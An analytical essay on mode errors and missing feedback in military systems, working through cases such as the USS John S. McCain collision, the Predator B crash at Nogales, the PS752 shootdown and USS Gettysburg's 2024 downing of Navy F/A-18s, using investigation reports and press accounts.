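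Later accounts usually say that the gun hit a target drone and then engaged it again as it fell towards the sea, with Iwo Jima behind it. If so, the drone still met the gun's targeting criteria after the exercise had achieved its purpose. Only an operator could have taken Iwo Jima into account, and he or she would have had to recognise the second engagement and stop it within seconds. This would be an automation surprise, but not a mode error unless the crew had misunderstood which mode the gun was in.

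In 1996, the Japanese destroyer Yugiri shot down an American A-6E Intruder during a multinational naval exercise in the Pacific. The War Zone's *The Last Time a Japanese Warship Shot Down a U.S. Navy Plane* reports that the aircraft, from the carrier USS Independence, was towing a target. Both crew members ejected and survived. A towed target follows the same path at the same speed as the aircraft pulling it, so criteria based on motion do little to tell them apart.

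By most accounts, an officer on Yugiri gave the order to fire before the aircraft was out of the gun's range. That would be a mistake about timing rather than mode, since he meant the gun to fire and it did. The crew knew in advance that a friendly aircraft would be there. To keep the exercise safe, they had to leave the gun disabled until only the target was within range.

### The Oerlikon gun at Lohatla

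In October 2007, an Oerlikon anti-aircraft gun killed nine South African soldiers during an exercise at Lohatla, an army training area. The South African military's inquiry blamed a mechanical failure. The accident might look like mode confusion because guns of this type have a selector that switches between manual and powered movement, and a gun could move under power when its crew expect to control it by hand.

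Either of the two explanations could account for a crew wrongly believing that a gun is in hand operation. Suppose that the selector is at "hand" but a broken part inside lets the motor drive the gun. The crew have read the selector correctly, and nothing in their training or attention has failed. The same belief would be a loss of mode awareness if the selector worked and was at "power".

Whether a mode error occurred also depends on what the crew did. If they gave a command that would have been safe in hand operation, their action would fit the definition of a mode error, even though a broken part had misled them. If the gun moved and fired without any command, they made no such error. A clearer label on the selector would not help in either case. The crew would need an indication of what the mechanism was actually doing, or a physical barrier to keep the barrels from pointing at people.

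### Enabling a gun before the threat appears

At 600 miles per hour, an Exocet covers a mile in six seconds. Phalanx can destroy a missile only within about a mile, so an operator in manual mode has a few seconds to see the recommendation and fire. If the gun is in standby, someone also has to change the mode. Patriot crews used automatic mode against ballistic missiles largely because they too had little time, though a Patriot engagement allows more than a Phalanx one.

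The crew therefore have to enable the gun while the threat is still only an aircraft, and probably a harmless one. The U.S. Naval Institute article argues that Stark's tactical action officer should have switched Phalanx to automatic when the Mirage turned towards the ship. Three days before the attack, the destroyer USS Coontz had taken similar precautions when another Mirage came within 39 miles. The crew asked the aircraft to identify itself, turned the ship to bring its weapons to bear, loaded a missile on the launcher and armed the chaff, but the aircraft never turned towards them.

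Brindel's reason for avoiding automatic mode was still sound. Iraqi aircraft flew overhead every day, so a captain who kept Phalanx in automatic throughout a patrol would have risked many times, for each real attack, shooting down a friendly aircraft. Waiting to switch to automatic until an aircraft turned towards the ship would have reduced that risk, because most flew past. But the defence would then have depended on somebody noticing the turn, which Stark's crew missed for two minutes.

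Everyone who relies on a gun's mode setting has to know what it is, even if it was chosen hours earlier. A captain may choose manual in the morning and be in his cabin when the gun is needed, while the operator who knows it is in standby may be out of the room. A gun may also stay in automatic after the threat has passed, when the next object in front of it is a decoy or a friendly aircraft. An indicator on the operator's panel is not enough if the captain, the watch officers and sometimes the crew of a neighbouring ship also need to know the mode.

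According to *Last line of defense*, by the manufacturer RTX, the later Block 1B version of Phalanx has control stations where operators can track a target and identify it by sight before the gun engages it. This could protect an aircraft towing a target, provided the operator has time to look and the gun is not already free to fire.

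## Failures at handover, restart and relocation, 2001 to 2020

Four accidents between 2001 and 2020 bear on mode confusion because, according to official investigations or press reports, equipment changed state without its operator noticing. This happened when one control station took over from another, when a device restarted, or when a launcher moved to a new position. The accidents were a destroyer's collision with a tanker, the crash of a border-patrol drone, an American bomb that fell on American and Afghan troops, and the shooting down of an airliner over Tehran. No weapon fired automatically in any of them, and nobody fired anything in the first two.

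### USS John S. McCain, 2017

Shortly before dawn on 21 August 2017, the destroyer USS John S. McCain turned left into the path of the tanker Alnic MC in the Singapore Strait. The collision killed ten American sailors and injured 48. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision between US Navy Destroyer John S McCain and Tanker Alnic MC*, describes a "perceived loss of steering". The steering worked throughout, but control of it had shifted to another station on the bridge, and nobody on the bridge realised.

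The ship had a new Integrated Bridge and Navigation System, with touch screens for steering and speed. The helmsman sat at one station, and a second sailor could control the speed from the "lee helm" station next to him. Several other stations could take over the steering, including one near the stern called After Steering, but only one station could steer at a time.

In the system's computer-assisted mode, steering moved to another station only if the sailors at both stations acknowledged the change. In backup manual mode, any station could take over steering without another station's acknowledgement. Miller, Rose and colleagues, who investigated the collision for the news organisation ProPublica, explain that this would let sailors elsewhere steer without waiting for approval if an attack destroyed the bridge.

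The captain, Commander Alfredo Sanchez, often used backup manual mode. The new system had raised 63 alerts that month, mostly about steering, and he had stopped trusting its automated functions in crowded water. According to Soule, in *HRO 9k Collision at Sea*, a summary of the official reports, Sanchez thought backup manual gave a more direct link between the console and the steering. The Navy's written guidance named computer-assisted steering as the normal mode, but other captains shared his preference. At 04:36 he ordered the crew to switch to backup manual, which removed the automation and the safeguard against one station accidentally taking the steering from another.

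At about 05:19, Sanchez saw the helmsman struggling to steer and adjust the speed at the same time. He told the crew to leave the steering at the helm and transfer throttle control to the lee helm. At 05:20:39, before control of either throttle had been transferred, steering control shifted to the lee helm. Nobody has established who did this. The three sailors at the console all denied touching a control that could have caused it, but the system's logs recorded no fault. The NTSB's findings, reprinted in PassageMaker's *NTSB report McCain collision*, say the shift was probably a one-sided transfer made from the lee helm.

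The transfer centred the rudders. The helmsman had been holding up to four degrees of right rudder against the current, so the ship began to drift left. He turned the wheel one way and then the other, without effect. An indicator on his screen showed which station had control, but only in a small box of green text slightly larger than ordinary print. He called out a loss of steering, as the Navy had trained him to do.

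His mistake fits the definition of a mode error. The station setting determined what the wheel did, and turning the wheel would have been right if his station had still had control.

The transfer also changed the steering mode. According to the timeline in the US Navy's *USS Fitzgerald and USS John S McCain Collision Reports*, the lee helm took the steering in computer-assisted mode. Nobody had chosen to leave backup manual, so this was an indirect mode change. Soon afterward, the crew had to respond to a perceived loss of steering, and the first step in the procedure was to press the "emergency-override-to-manual" button at the helm. The officer of the deck, who was responsible for the ship's safety and navigation, told investigators that she skipped this step because she believed the system was already in backup manual mode. The NTSB concluded that pressing the button would have restored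 control and would probably have prevented the collision.

Few military accidents provide such good evidence of a mode error. The Navy reconstructed the actual mode, the officer described what she believed, and the NTSB judged the effect of the omission. But the mode was only part of her misunderstanding. The button also transferred steering control to the station where it was pressed, so it would have helped even in backup manual. She must also have thought that the helm still had control, or not have known everything the button did.

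Other sailors, including the helmsman, wrongly thought the button sent steering control to After Steering. Miller and colleagues found this belief widespread aboard. Sailors at After Steering took control at 05:23:01. Someone then pressed the button on the bridge, apparently to give them control, but this took control away from them. After Steering regained it at 05:23:27.

The After Steering console also had a rudder order of 33 degrees left, which had no effect until the console took control. Naval Safety Command's *USS John S McCain Collision* describes how the rudder then swung hard left, surprising the sailor at the console. The Navy's 2017 report faulted him for not checking the angle before he took over.

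### The unlinked throttles

The crew could link, or "gang", the throttles for the destroyer's two propeller shafts so that moving one throttle on the screen moved both. But the crew had to transfer control of the shafts to the lee helm one at a time, and the throttles became unlinked in the process. The lee helm received control of the port shaft at 05:20:47 and the starboard shaft at 05:22:04.

Sanchez then ordered the ship to slow to 10 knots. The lee helmsman lowered the port throttle, and only the port shaft slowed. The starboard propeller kept turning at its earlier speed, which pushed the bow further left. This was another mode error, since the same movement would have slowed both shafts if the throttles had been linked. The lee helmsman remembered ticking the box that linked them, but the Navy and the NTSB found that the throttles had stayed separate.

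The Navy's timeline shows how much this mattered:

| Time | Event | Ship's course | Turn to the left, in degrees per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 05:21:00 | The helmsman reports a loss of steering | 228.7° | 0.26 |
| 05:22:04 | The lee helm takes control of the starboard shaft | 216.1° | 0.25 |
| 05:22:40 | The port shaft has slowed but the starboard shaft has not | 204.4° | 0.41 |
| 05:23:24 | The lee helmsman matches the throttles | 182.8° | 0.54 |
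| 05:23:44 | Right rudder almost stops the turn | 177° | 0.04 |
| 05:23:58 | The tanker's bow strikes the destroyer | | |

The ship turned about 13 degrees in the minute after the helmsman's report and another 33 degrees in the next 80 seconds. The turn had already quickened before After Steering first took control, so the throttles must have caused much of the increase.

Poor displays only partly explain why nobody noticed. When NTSB investigators visited a similar destroyer, they could read the propeller speeds from almost anywhere on the bridge. But Sanchez and his second-in-command were concentrating on the steering, which had given many alarms before. Sanchez remembered staring at an indicator that showed the rudders centred while the ship kept turning. They had diagnosed a steering failure, so they had little reason to look at the instruments that would have shown why the ship was turning.

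### Crew error and design

The Navy's 2017 report listed three causes: loss of situational awareness after mistakes with the controls, failure to follow the rules for avoiding collisions, and insufficient knowledge of the steering and propulsion systems. It did not list the design of the controls. The NTSB held the Navy mainly responsible because its weak oversight had led to insufficient training and inadequate procedures. It also found that the touch-screen design had made the crew's errors more likely.

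The evidence of poor training is strong. The ship's written procedures did not explain how to transfer steering or thrust between stations, and sailors could qualify without showing they could do it. The chief petty officer responsible for training them had received at most an hour of instruction. Several of the sailors on watch had come from a cruiser with different controls. Shephard Media's *'Sudden turn' by US warship led to collision* reports that a separate inquiry in Singapore also criticised the failure to compensate for those differences. The 14 people on the bridge had averaged about five hours of rest in the previous 24.

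Sanchez's decisions contributed too. He had delayed calling a larger and more experienced team to the bridge, against his officers' advice, and the Navy judged that a collision would have been unlikely if he had called it in time. He also rearranged the controls while other ships were close by. The system had been in service on destroyers for six years without a major accident, which suggests that its design alone was not enough to cause one.

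Even so, the system's design was part of the reason the sailors needed so much training. Transferring throttle control between stations took several menu steps, and the screen made mistakes easy to miss. After the collision, the Navy warned all its destroyers that the system's flexibility could cause "loss of awareness of control location". It also told captains to assign steering and speed to separate sailors, as Sanchez had tried to do.

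Publicly, however, the Navy still emphasised the crew's failings, and a spokesman told ProPublica that complacency and indifference had compounded the crew's errors. Dekker and Hollnagel's objection to such labels applies here. The investigators' interviews and the ship's data are much more informative because they show which settings the crew misunderstood and when. Sanchez and the chief petty officer pleaded guilty to dereliction of duty.

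In August 2019 the Navy announced that it would return to physical throttles. USNI News' *Navy Reverting DDGs Back to Physical Throttles* (2019) quotes an official who expected the equipment to come almost as a kit that could be installed without a major overhaul. Schogol (2019), in *Navy putting physical throttles on destroyers*, reports that sailors surveyed overwhelmingly preferred physical controls. The levers would work alongside the touch screens, and the Navy planned to install them first on USS Ramage in the summer of 2020. Anyone on the bridge could see whether the levers matched, and a lock could join them mechanically.

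The levers would have made the mismatch more obvious, but they would not have shown which station controlled the steering. To address this, the NTSB recommended that destroyers with this system steer in computer-assisted modes except in an emergency, according to Naval Technology. This would restore the requirement that two people agree to a transfer.

### Predator B at Nogales, 2006

A physical lever can also mislead if its function changes. On 25 April 2006, US Customs and Border Protection was using a Predator B, a large unmanned aircraft, to patrol the Mexican border. At about 03:50, after its engine had stopped, the aircraft hit the ground about 10 nautical miles north-west of the airport at Nogales, Arizona. AeroSafety World (2007) reports substantial damage to the aircraft but no injuries on the ground.

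The crew controlled it from a ground station with two nearly identical consoles. In a letter recommending changes after the crash, the NTSB explained that the pilot flew from the first console, while a Border Patrol agent operated the aircraft's camera from the second. Either console could fly the aircraft. Each had a "condition lever" with three positions, and its function depended on what the console was controlling:

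| Position of the condition lever | When the console flies the aircraft | When the console operates the camera |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | Opens the engine's fuel valve | Opens the camera's iris wider |
| Middle | Closes the fuel valve and stops the engine | Locks the iris |
| Aft | Feathers the propeller, turning its blades edge-on to the airflow | Narrows the iris |

accidents.app's *Aviation Accident Summaries*, which reproduces the NTSB's narrative, adds that the camera operator typically kept the lever in the middle. The usual setting for the camera was therefore the one that would stop the engine.

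During the flight the pilot's console locked up, and he switched control to a second one. Its lever was in a position that closed the fuel valve, so the valve closed as soon as that console took control. The checklist required him to match the second console's lever to the first console's before switching, but he missed this step. Like the order to ready the Patriot launchers near Karbala, the switch was an ordinary action whose effect depended on an earlier setting.

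The After Steering console on the McCain had the same weakness. Its rudder order was set to 33 degrees left, which had no effect until sailors there took control. On both consoles, the dangerous setting was visible before the handover but became harmful only afterwards, when there was little time to correct it.

The missed step fits the definition of a mode error by omission, because leaving the lever alone would have been right if the console had still been operating the camera. But the pilot had chosen to switch consoles, so he presumably knew which one would fly the aircraft. He may never have learned that the lever's function would change, in which case his mental model was wrong. Or he may have known and forgotten it while dealing with the lockup, which would be closer to what Sarter and Woods called inert knowledge.

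The NTSB named the pilot's failure to use the checklist and the absence of a flight instructor as the probable cause (*Public Meeting of October 16, 2007*, 2007). Customs and Border Protection had approved the pilot to fly the Predator B only with an instructor in the ground station. The board also listed repeated, unresolved console lockups and the manufacturer's inadequate maintenance procedures as factors.

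Before takeoff, the first console could not establish a link with the aircraft, so a technician switched the main processor cards, according to the Aviation Safety Network. SKYbrary's *Q9, vicinity Nogales USA, 2006* notes that the checklist called for pilots in both seats before switching consoles, and a pilot at the second console might have noticed the lever. The agency said its own procedures assigned this co-pilot's role to the avionics technician.

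Carrigan, Long and colleagues, in *Human Factors Analysis of Predator B Crash*, also traced the crash directly to a display failure and a failed transfer of control. But they used a classification system to look for weaknesses in supervision and organisation behind the operator's mistake, and concluded that the NTSB had not addressed many of them. Their approach is useful here because the checklist step existed only to compensate for a lever with two functions. Each lockup made the pilot rely on that step again, usually when he was already dealing with another problem.

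### A GPS receiver in Afghanistan, 2001

On 5 December 2001, an American bomb killed three US Special Forces soldiers and several Afghan allies north of Kandahar. Pentagon officials said the same day that it was a 2,000-pound Joint Direct Attack Munition, or JDAM, according to PBS NewsHour's *Three U.S. Soldiers Killed in "Friendly Fire" Incident* (2001). A JDAM steers itself to coordinates by satellite navigation, so it can work correctly and still hit the wrong place if the coordinates are wrong.

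The best-known explanation comes from a March 2002 Washington Post article, *'Friendly Fire' Deaths Traced to Dead Battery* (Loeb, 2002). An air controller with the troops was using a hand-held GPS receiver to calculate the coordinates of a Taliban outpost for a B-52 bomber. After he entered the target, the battery died and he replaced it. He did not realise that the receiver would start up showing its own position, and he passed those coordinates on. The bomb hit a command post occupied by American troops and their Afghan allies. Hamid Karzai, soon to be Afghanistan's interim prime minister, was among the injured.

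On this account, replacing the battery changed the numbers on the screen from the target's position to the position of the man holding the receiver. Reading them out would have been correct if the receiver had kept the target's position in memory. This is close to a mode error caused by an indirect mode change, since the controller wanted only to restore power.

The change from the target's coordinates to the controller's own would have been hard to notice, because both have the same format and nearby positions share most of their digits. For example, two points one nautical mile apart on a north–south line differ by one minute of latitude. To notice the change, the controller would have needed to remember the target's coordinates, have them written down, or recognise his own.

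However, the account is poorly sourced. Loeb attributed it to one unnamed senior defence official. Dawn's *Karzai lucky to be alive* (2002) repeated it the next day and credited the Post. The website Backspace also credited the Post and quoted the article at length. Time's *The Curse of Friendly Fire*, written more than a decade later, states it as fact, but none of the three retellings adds a second witness.

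Before the Post's article, StrategyPage's *Warplanes* (2001), a weak source, had mentioned wrongly entered coordinates, jammed steering fins, a loss of satellite signals in a deep valley and a miscalculated target height as possible causes. The bomb hit the command post, which counts against most of these. A jammed fin, for example, could have sent it anywhere nearby, so hitting the post would have been a coincidence, whereas a hit there is what one would expect if the aircraft received the controller's own position.

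That makes wrong coordinates the most likely cause, but it does not confirm the part about the battery. The controller could have sent his own position for another reason, such as reading the wrong entry on the receiver or mixing up two sets of figures under pressure. Only his testimony or an examination of the receiver could show why he sent it. The incident is a plausible example of a misleading restart, but the evidence is much weaker than in the McCain or Nogales investigations.

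### Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752, 2020

On 8 January 2020, an air-defence unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guards fired two missiles at a Ukrainian Boeing 737-800 that had just left Tehran for Kyiv. All 176 people on board died. Earlier that night, Iran had launched ballistic missiles at US troops in Iraq to avenge the American killing of General Qassem Soleimani, and its forces expected a counterattack. WGBH's *Iranian Report Details Chain of Mistakes in Shooting Down Ukrainian Passenger Plane* (2020) reports that Iran took several days to admit shooting down the airliner, which it said its forces had mistaken for a US missile.

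The weapon was a Tor, a Russian-designed short-range system that carries its radar and missiles on one vehicle. The radar measures an aircraft's direction relative to the vehicle. Converting this into a compass bearing requires the vehicle's heading, so the crew must realign the system after every move.

The unit had moved at 04:54 that morning. Iran's Civil Aviation Organization wrote in a July 2020 report that a human error in the alignment procedure had left the radar misaligned by 107 degrees, according to AFP's *Iran blames misaligned radar shooting down Ukrainian jet*. The EurAsian Times describes the mistake more specifically as a failure to reset the direction of north.

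An error of 107 degrees can make an aircraft due north of the radar appear slightly south of due east on the display. Its displayed direction of flight shifts by the same angle. Its distance, height and speed remain correct, and all the other tracks rotate with it, so the picture looks normal unless the operator can compare it with something outside the system.

The error led the unit to mistake the departing airliner for a hostile aircraft or missile heading towards Tehran, according to AIN's *Iran Says Air Defense System Failings Caused PS752 Shootdown* (2020). The military's air-defence coordination centre had cleared the flight to leave, but the unit could not reach its command centre, as Prothom Alo's *Iran blames bad communication, alignment for jet shootdown* reports. The operator fired the first missile without the confirmation that procedures required.

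A person decided to fire, so the launch was not automatic. The operator was wrong about what the bearings on his screen meant, but nothing in Iran's account suggests that he was wrong about the Tor's engagement mode. If that account is true, he interpreted the picture much as he should have with an aligned radar. The case resembles the possible mix-up over track numbers aboard USS Vincennes, where a familiar number had come to refer to a different aircraft.

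Iran kept to this explanation in its 285-page final report of March 2021, which Iran International's *Ukrainian Flight Shot Down As Misidentified Target, Iran Final Report Claims* summarises. Canada, whose citizens were among the dead, said that the report appeared incomplete and that it "makes no attempt to answer critical questions", according to Reuters' *Iran's final report blames air defence operator error for Ukraine plane crash* (2021). SBS News' *Iran says 'human error' to blame for downing of Ukrainian passenger plane* reports that a senior Ukrainian official, speaking anonymously to AFP, had already called the July 2020 version "not particularly credible" because Iran had changed its story too often.

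Neither objection disproves the misalignment. The Ukrainian official questioned Iran's honesty, and Canada objected to what the report left out. Both had good reason to be sceptical, because Iran was investigating its own forces, had denied responsibility for days, and controlled the launcher and its crew. Outsiders would need the unit's data to verify a precise figure such as "107 degrees".

FlightGlobal pointed out that four other flights left the same airport between 05:00 and 05:39, after the unit had moved, and nobody fired at them. If the radar was already misaligned, it would have displaced those aircraft on the screen too, so the misalignment cannot by itself explain why the operator chose Flight 752. The crew may have been on higher alert by then, or may not have been watching the earlier departures. The other aircraft may also have taken routes that looked less threatening when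 rotated. Each possibility is consistent with Iran's account, but depends on a fact beyond the misalignment.

A misaligned radar could have made the airliner look hostile, but it does not explain why the operator fired without the required confirmation. The lost connection may have mattered as much as the misalignment, because the coordination centre knew about the flight and the operator apparently did not.

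### Missing feedback

At each of these transitions, the equipment either switched to a value that the operators had not chosen for their current purpose or kept one that no longer applied. The cases differed in whether anyone could have seen the value beforehand and in how soon its effects became obvious.

| Transition | Value that took effect | Where an operator could have seen it | First obvious effect |
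|---|---|---|---|
| Steering moves to the McCain's lee helm | Rudders centred | The rudder indicator, though only a small box named the station in control | The helmsman's wheel stopped working |
| Steering moves to After Steering | Rudder 33 degrees left | The After Steering console | The rudder swung left |
| Control moves to the Predator's second console | Fuel valve closed | The position of the lever | The engine lost power |
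| The GPS receiver restarts, on the Post's account | The user's own position | The coordinates on the screen | The bomb hit the command post |
| The Tor moves, on Iran's account | A wrong direction of north | The alignment settings, or a known aircraft in the wrong place | The missiles hit the airliner |

The McCain's helmsman noticed within seconds that the wheel had no effect, but he had no clear indication of the cause. A transfer of control felt the same at the wheel as a broken steering system, and the crew spent the next three minutes responding to a failure that had not occurred. A more prominent message that the lee helm had control might have corrected their mistake at once.

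The Predator's pilot needed a warning before he switched consoles, while the two levers were in different positions and the engine was still running. He needed to know that the second console would close the fuel valve when it took control. By the time the engine stopped, the valve had already closed. An indicator of the valve's current position on the first console would not have helped, because it would correctly have shown the valve open until the switch.

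According to the reported accounts, the air controller and the Tor operator had no sign of trouble as obvious as a dead wheel or a failed engine. Wrong coordinates look as precise as correct ones, and a rotated radar picture behaves like an aligned one. To detect the error, they would have needed a warning that the equipment had restarted or lacked a valid alignment, or they would have had to compare its output with an independent source.

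The four earlier departures may have given the Tor's crew such a source. If the radar was on and already misaligned, airliners leaving a known airport would have appeared where no departing airliner should have been. A crew that recognised them could have found the error more than half an hour before Flight 752 took off.

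## USS Gettysburg and two Navy F/A-18s, December 2024

In the early hours of 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired missiles at two US Navy F/A-18F Super Hornets as they returned to the aircraft carrier USS Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The first missile destroyed one jet, whose two crew members ejected and survived. The second narrowly missed the other jet. The cruiser also targeted a third friendly aircraft but did not fire at it.

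Gettysburg had several ways to recognise a friendly jet, whereas the Tor's crew in Tehran apparently could not reach anyone who knew what the aircraft on their screen was. The ship carried Aegis, the same combat system as USS Vincennes, and could receive IFF replies, position reports from the aircraft themselves, and tracks from other ships. In December 2025 the Navy released a heavily redacted version of its 152-page investigation, which found that some of these sources had been failing for weeks. According to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the sailors on watch did not know IFF was not working.

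### The night of the shootdown

Gettysburg was the air-defence commander for the strike group made up of the carrier Truman and its escorts. The group had been in the Red Sea for about a week, protecting shipping from Houthi forces in Yemen. On the evening of 21 December it launched its first strikes on Houthi targets. The Houthis responded sooner than the cruiser's crew expected, and the group spent several hours defending itself against drones and anti-ship cruise missiles, as Fabey reported in *Investigations highlight mishaps of USS Harry S Truman deployment in Red Sea*.

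To meet the attack, commanders reassigned some of the strike aircraft to air defense. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the change surprised Gettysburg's captain, Justin Hodges, who called his superiors to express concern. When commanders later ordered the defending jets back to the carrier, the watch was changing in the cruiser's combat information center and a helicopter was landing on the ship. Observers aboard the cruiser believed that all friendly aircraft had already landed. The two Super Hornets appeared as "unknown" instead of "friendly", and the crew took them for cruise missiles.

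Gettysburg fired both missiles between 23:25 and 23:26 GMT on 21 December, which was 22 December in the Red Sea. The crew of the first jet, which was serving as a tanker, had been looking for an attack drone and assumed the cruiser was shooting at the drone. They ejected after the missile turned towards them. About a minute later, the crew of the second jet, which had recently taken fuel from the first, saw another missile launch. The pilot lit the afterburners to gain speed. The missile's motor burned out, and it missed the jet by about 100 feet, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025).

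The public broadcaster WHRO (2025) reports that somebody aboard the cruiser yelled "abort", which stopped the attack on the third aircraft. At 23:25, the lawyer on the strike group's staff had noticed blue tracks, which mark friendly forces, where there had supposedly been an enemy missile. Then a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." Even so, the battle watch captain, the officer in charge of the staff's watch, gave no order to stop firing for almost five minutes.

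### How each source of identity failed

Several watchstanders told investigators that the ship's IFF failed often and in different ways. Old replies stayed on the screen. Replies in Mode 5, an encrypted form that only friendly aircraft can give, did not appear. At other times the system failed to match IFF replies with tracks from the ship's shared tracking network. An aircraft could therefore reply correctly and still appear on the console not to have replied. When the RAF Tornado was lost in 2003, by contrast, the fault was in the aircraft's own equipment.

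Link 16 is a data link through which ships and aircraft exchange tracks. Each aircraft also uses it to report its own position and identity, so a ship can label the matching radar track as friendly. The cruiser's link had deteriorated over several weeks. On the night of the shootdown, it failed at about 18:00 and came back just after 21:00, more than two hours before the cruiser fired. But the investigation lists a problem with the aircraft's position reports among the ship's deficiencies, so a working link did not guarantee that a jet's report reached the console.

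The shared tracking network, the Cooperative Engagement Capability, combines radar data from several ships and aircraft into common tracks. Its condition that night is less clear. According to Business Insider, the investigation described a "significant degradation" of the ship's core system for working with other units, which the Navy had noticed early in the deployment. Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who had commanded three Aegis cruisers, wrote in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, published by Station HYPO, that the network was down during the shootdown and that the ship's crew knew this but had not reported it. His essay appeared in early 2025, before the Navy released its report, and relied on unnamed sources.

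The cruiser had also reduced the coverage of its main search radar to avoid harming the helicopter, and restored it only shortly before firing. The radar on an E-2D Hawkeye, an aircraft that monitors the airspace from above the fleet, was malfunctioning too. A jet that leaves radar coverage may reappear as a new track, without the identity the crew had given the old one. Eyer describes something similar, in which an operator had received a valid IFF reply from the jet before the helicopter operation, but the crew mistook the jet for an incoming missile when the radar detected it again.

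| Source of identity | Reported problem | Probable effect on the cruiser's screens |
|---|---|---|
| IFF | Intermittent failures of several kinds | An old reply, no reply, or a reply without a matching track |
| Link 16 | Repeated outages and a problem with aircraft position reports | No report to mark the radar track as friendly |
| Shared tracking network | Degraded, or completely down on Eyer's account | No friendly identity from another unit's track |
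| The cruiser's radar | Reduced coverage during the helicopter landing | Tracks disappeared and later came back as new ones |
| The Hawkeye's radar | A malfunction | Fewer tracks from the air to fill the gaps |

The effects in the table are partly inferred. Published accounts confirm the IFF symptoms and the "unknown" labels, but do not describe everything shown on any one console. Most of the faults would have removed evidence that an aircraft was friendly without indicating that equipment had failed. A Houthi missile would also have appeared without an IFF reply or a position report.

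A missing reply is strong evidence that a track is a missile only if the equipment works. As a hypothetical example, suppose that 98% of friendly aircraft show a valid reply when the equipment works, and that missiles never show one. A missing reply is then 50 times as likely from a missile as from a friendly aircraft. If faults aboard the ship leave only half of friendly aircraft showing a reply, it is only twice as likely. If the crew initially thought the two equally likely, the chance that a track with no reply is a missile falls from 98% to 67%.

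The missing signs may also have had a common cause. Eyer wrote that Mode 5 replies, aircraft position reports, and electronic warfare reports were all getting stuck in the part of the Aegis software that connects with IFF. Electronic warfare reports can identify an aircraft by its radar emissions. One operator had recognised the jet this way, he wrote, but reported it by pressing a button instead of speaking, and his report got stuck. If Eyer is right, the crew had less evidence than they seemed to have, because one program had blocked all three sources. The operators near Karbala in 2003 may have made the opposite mistake, treating two positive reports as independent when they had a single cause.

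The same fault could have disabled a final safeguard. According to Eyer, Aegis automatically sends a Mode 5 query before any missile launch, and the cruiser's missile system will not fire at a target that gives a valid reply. This safeguard protects a friendly aircraft only if the reply gets through. The Navy has since confirmed a software problem involving IFF. That makes Eyer's account more plausible, but it does not support his claim that all three kinds of message were stuck that night.

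### What the watch knew about IFF

The investigation attributes the misidentification partly to "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were working properly. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the operators who had just come on duty were unaware of the IFF malfunction. According to The War Zone, the crew had not properly reported the equipment failures up the chain of command.

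Watchstanders said that IFF failed frequently, but knowing that a system is unreliable does not tell a sailor whether it is working now. Intermittent faults make this harder to judge, because the equipment may work when somebody checks it and fail an hour later. The new watch needed to know the system's current state, and people leaving at the end of a long shift were a poor source for that. WHRO reports that some watchstanders had been on duty for more than nine hours.

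Most of the evidence for what the watch team believed comes from people who had reason to claim ignorance after shooting at their own side. However, the investigators criticised the crew severely and still accepted that they had held this false belief. A stronger test would be to check whether the consoles displayed any warning that IFF had failed, and whether someone could have overlooked it. The public accounts describe the symptoms of the failure but no such warning.

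Knowing about the IFF fault might not have saved the jet. The crew also believed that every friendly aircraft had landed, and anyone certain of that would have taken an unidentified track for an enemy even knowing that IFF was broken. A valid IFF reply would have directly contradicted that belief, whereas a warning that IFF was down could only have given the crew a reason to ask the carrier whether all its aircraft were back.

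### System health and engagement mode

The failure was one of feedback, because Gettysburg's crew did not know which parts of the system were working. The published accounts do not name the engagement mode, but nothing in them suggests that the crew mistook one mode for another. The cruiser did not fire by itself. The investigators judged the captain's "decision to engage", and no account describes either launch as a surprise to the people who controlled the missiles.

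Operators who are right about the engagement mode, and so about what the weapon will do, can still misinterpret the screen if they are wrong about the system's health. The captain of Gettysburg presumably knew that his order would launch missiles, as Captain Rogers did aboard Vincennes, but he did not know that a friendly jet could appear on his ship's consoles without any of the usual signs that it was friendly.

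System health is also harder to display than the engagement mode. The computer can read the mode from a setting, but it can show a fault only after detecting it, and the failed component may be the one that would have reported the failure. With IFF, the computer has to distinguish an aircraft that does not reply from a receiver that fails to detect the reply, even though it gets no signal in either case.

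Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025) reports that investigators also faulted the crew for relying too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology. This was automation bias to some extent, since the crew relied on the technology despite having seen IFF fail before. In the usual examples of automation bias, however, a machine makes the wrong identification, as with the "anti-radiation missile" label on the Tornado. Gettysburg's screens reportedly did not identify the two jets, so "unknown" was an accurate description of the system's information, and the crew misidentified them.

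A fault can also prevent a shootdown. In February 2024, a German frigate misidentified an American MQ-9 Reaper drone and fired at it, but the missiles never reached the drone because the ship's radar malfunctioned, according to Business Insider.

Friendly fire can also occur without a ship's combat system. Press reports attribute the loss of three US F-15Es over Kuwait in March 2026 to a Kuwaiti fighter pilot. If they are right, the pilot chose to fire, so an automatic mode aboard a ship or in a missile battery cannot explain those losses. Whether they resemble the Gettysburg case depends on what the pilot's displays showed and whether his means of identifying aircraft were working.

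### Training and unchallenged mistakes

U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists three contributing causes: too little joint training, a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, and poor cohesion across the strike group. Forceful backup is the Navy's term for speaking up, and persisting, when a colleague or superior seems to be making a mistake. The summary does not mention equipment. The Aviationist wrote that no mechanical failures contributed, although its own account includes malfunctions in IFF and the Hawkeye's radar. The investigation, as The War Zone quotes it, lists the condition of IFF and Link 16 among the circumstances of the shootdown, so the summary omits an important part of the explanation.

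Gettysburg spent seven of the 45 days before the shootdown with its strike group. A shortage of supply tankers had earlier cut a planned ten-day group exercise to two days, and one strike group official told investigators that they "never really got a chance to learn from the integration". The cruiser's crew did not help plan the 21 December strikes. Many in the combat information center did not understand when the aircraft would leave and return, or how the Houthis might respond. The air wing had prepared an air defense briefing, but it did not reach every unit, and the air defense commander had not fully approved it.

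Poor preparation helps explain why the crew wrongly thought that every aircraft had returned. In a well-rehearsed group, the cruiser's watch would have known which jets were still flying and where to expect them. It might then have recognised the Super Hornets by their timing and route, even without IFF. Training mattered most when the electronic sources failed, so poor preparation and the electronic failures are complementary explanations.

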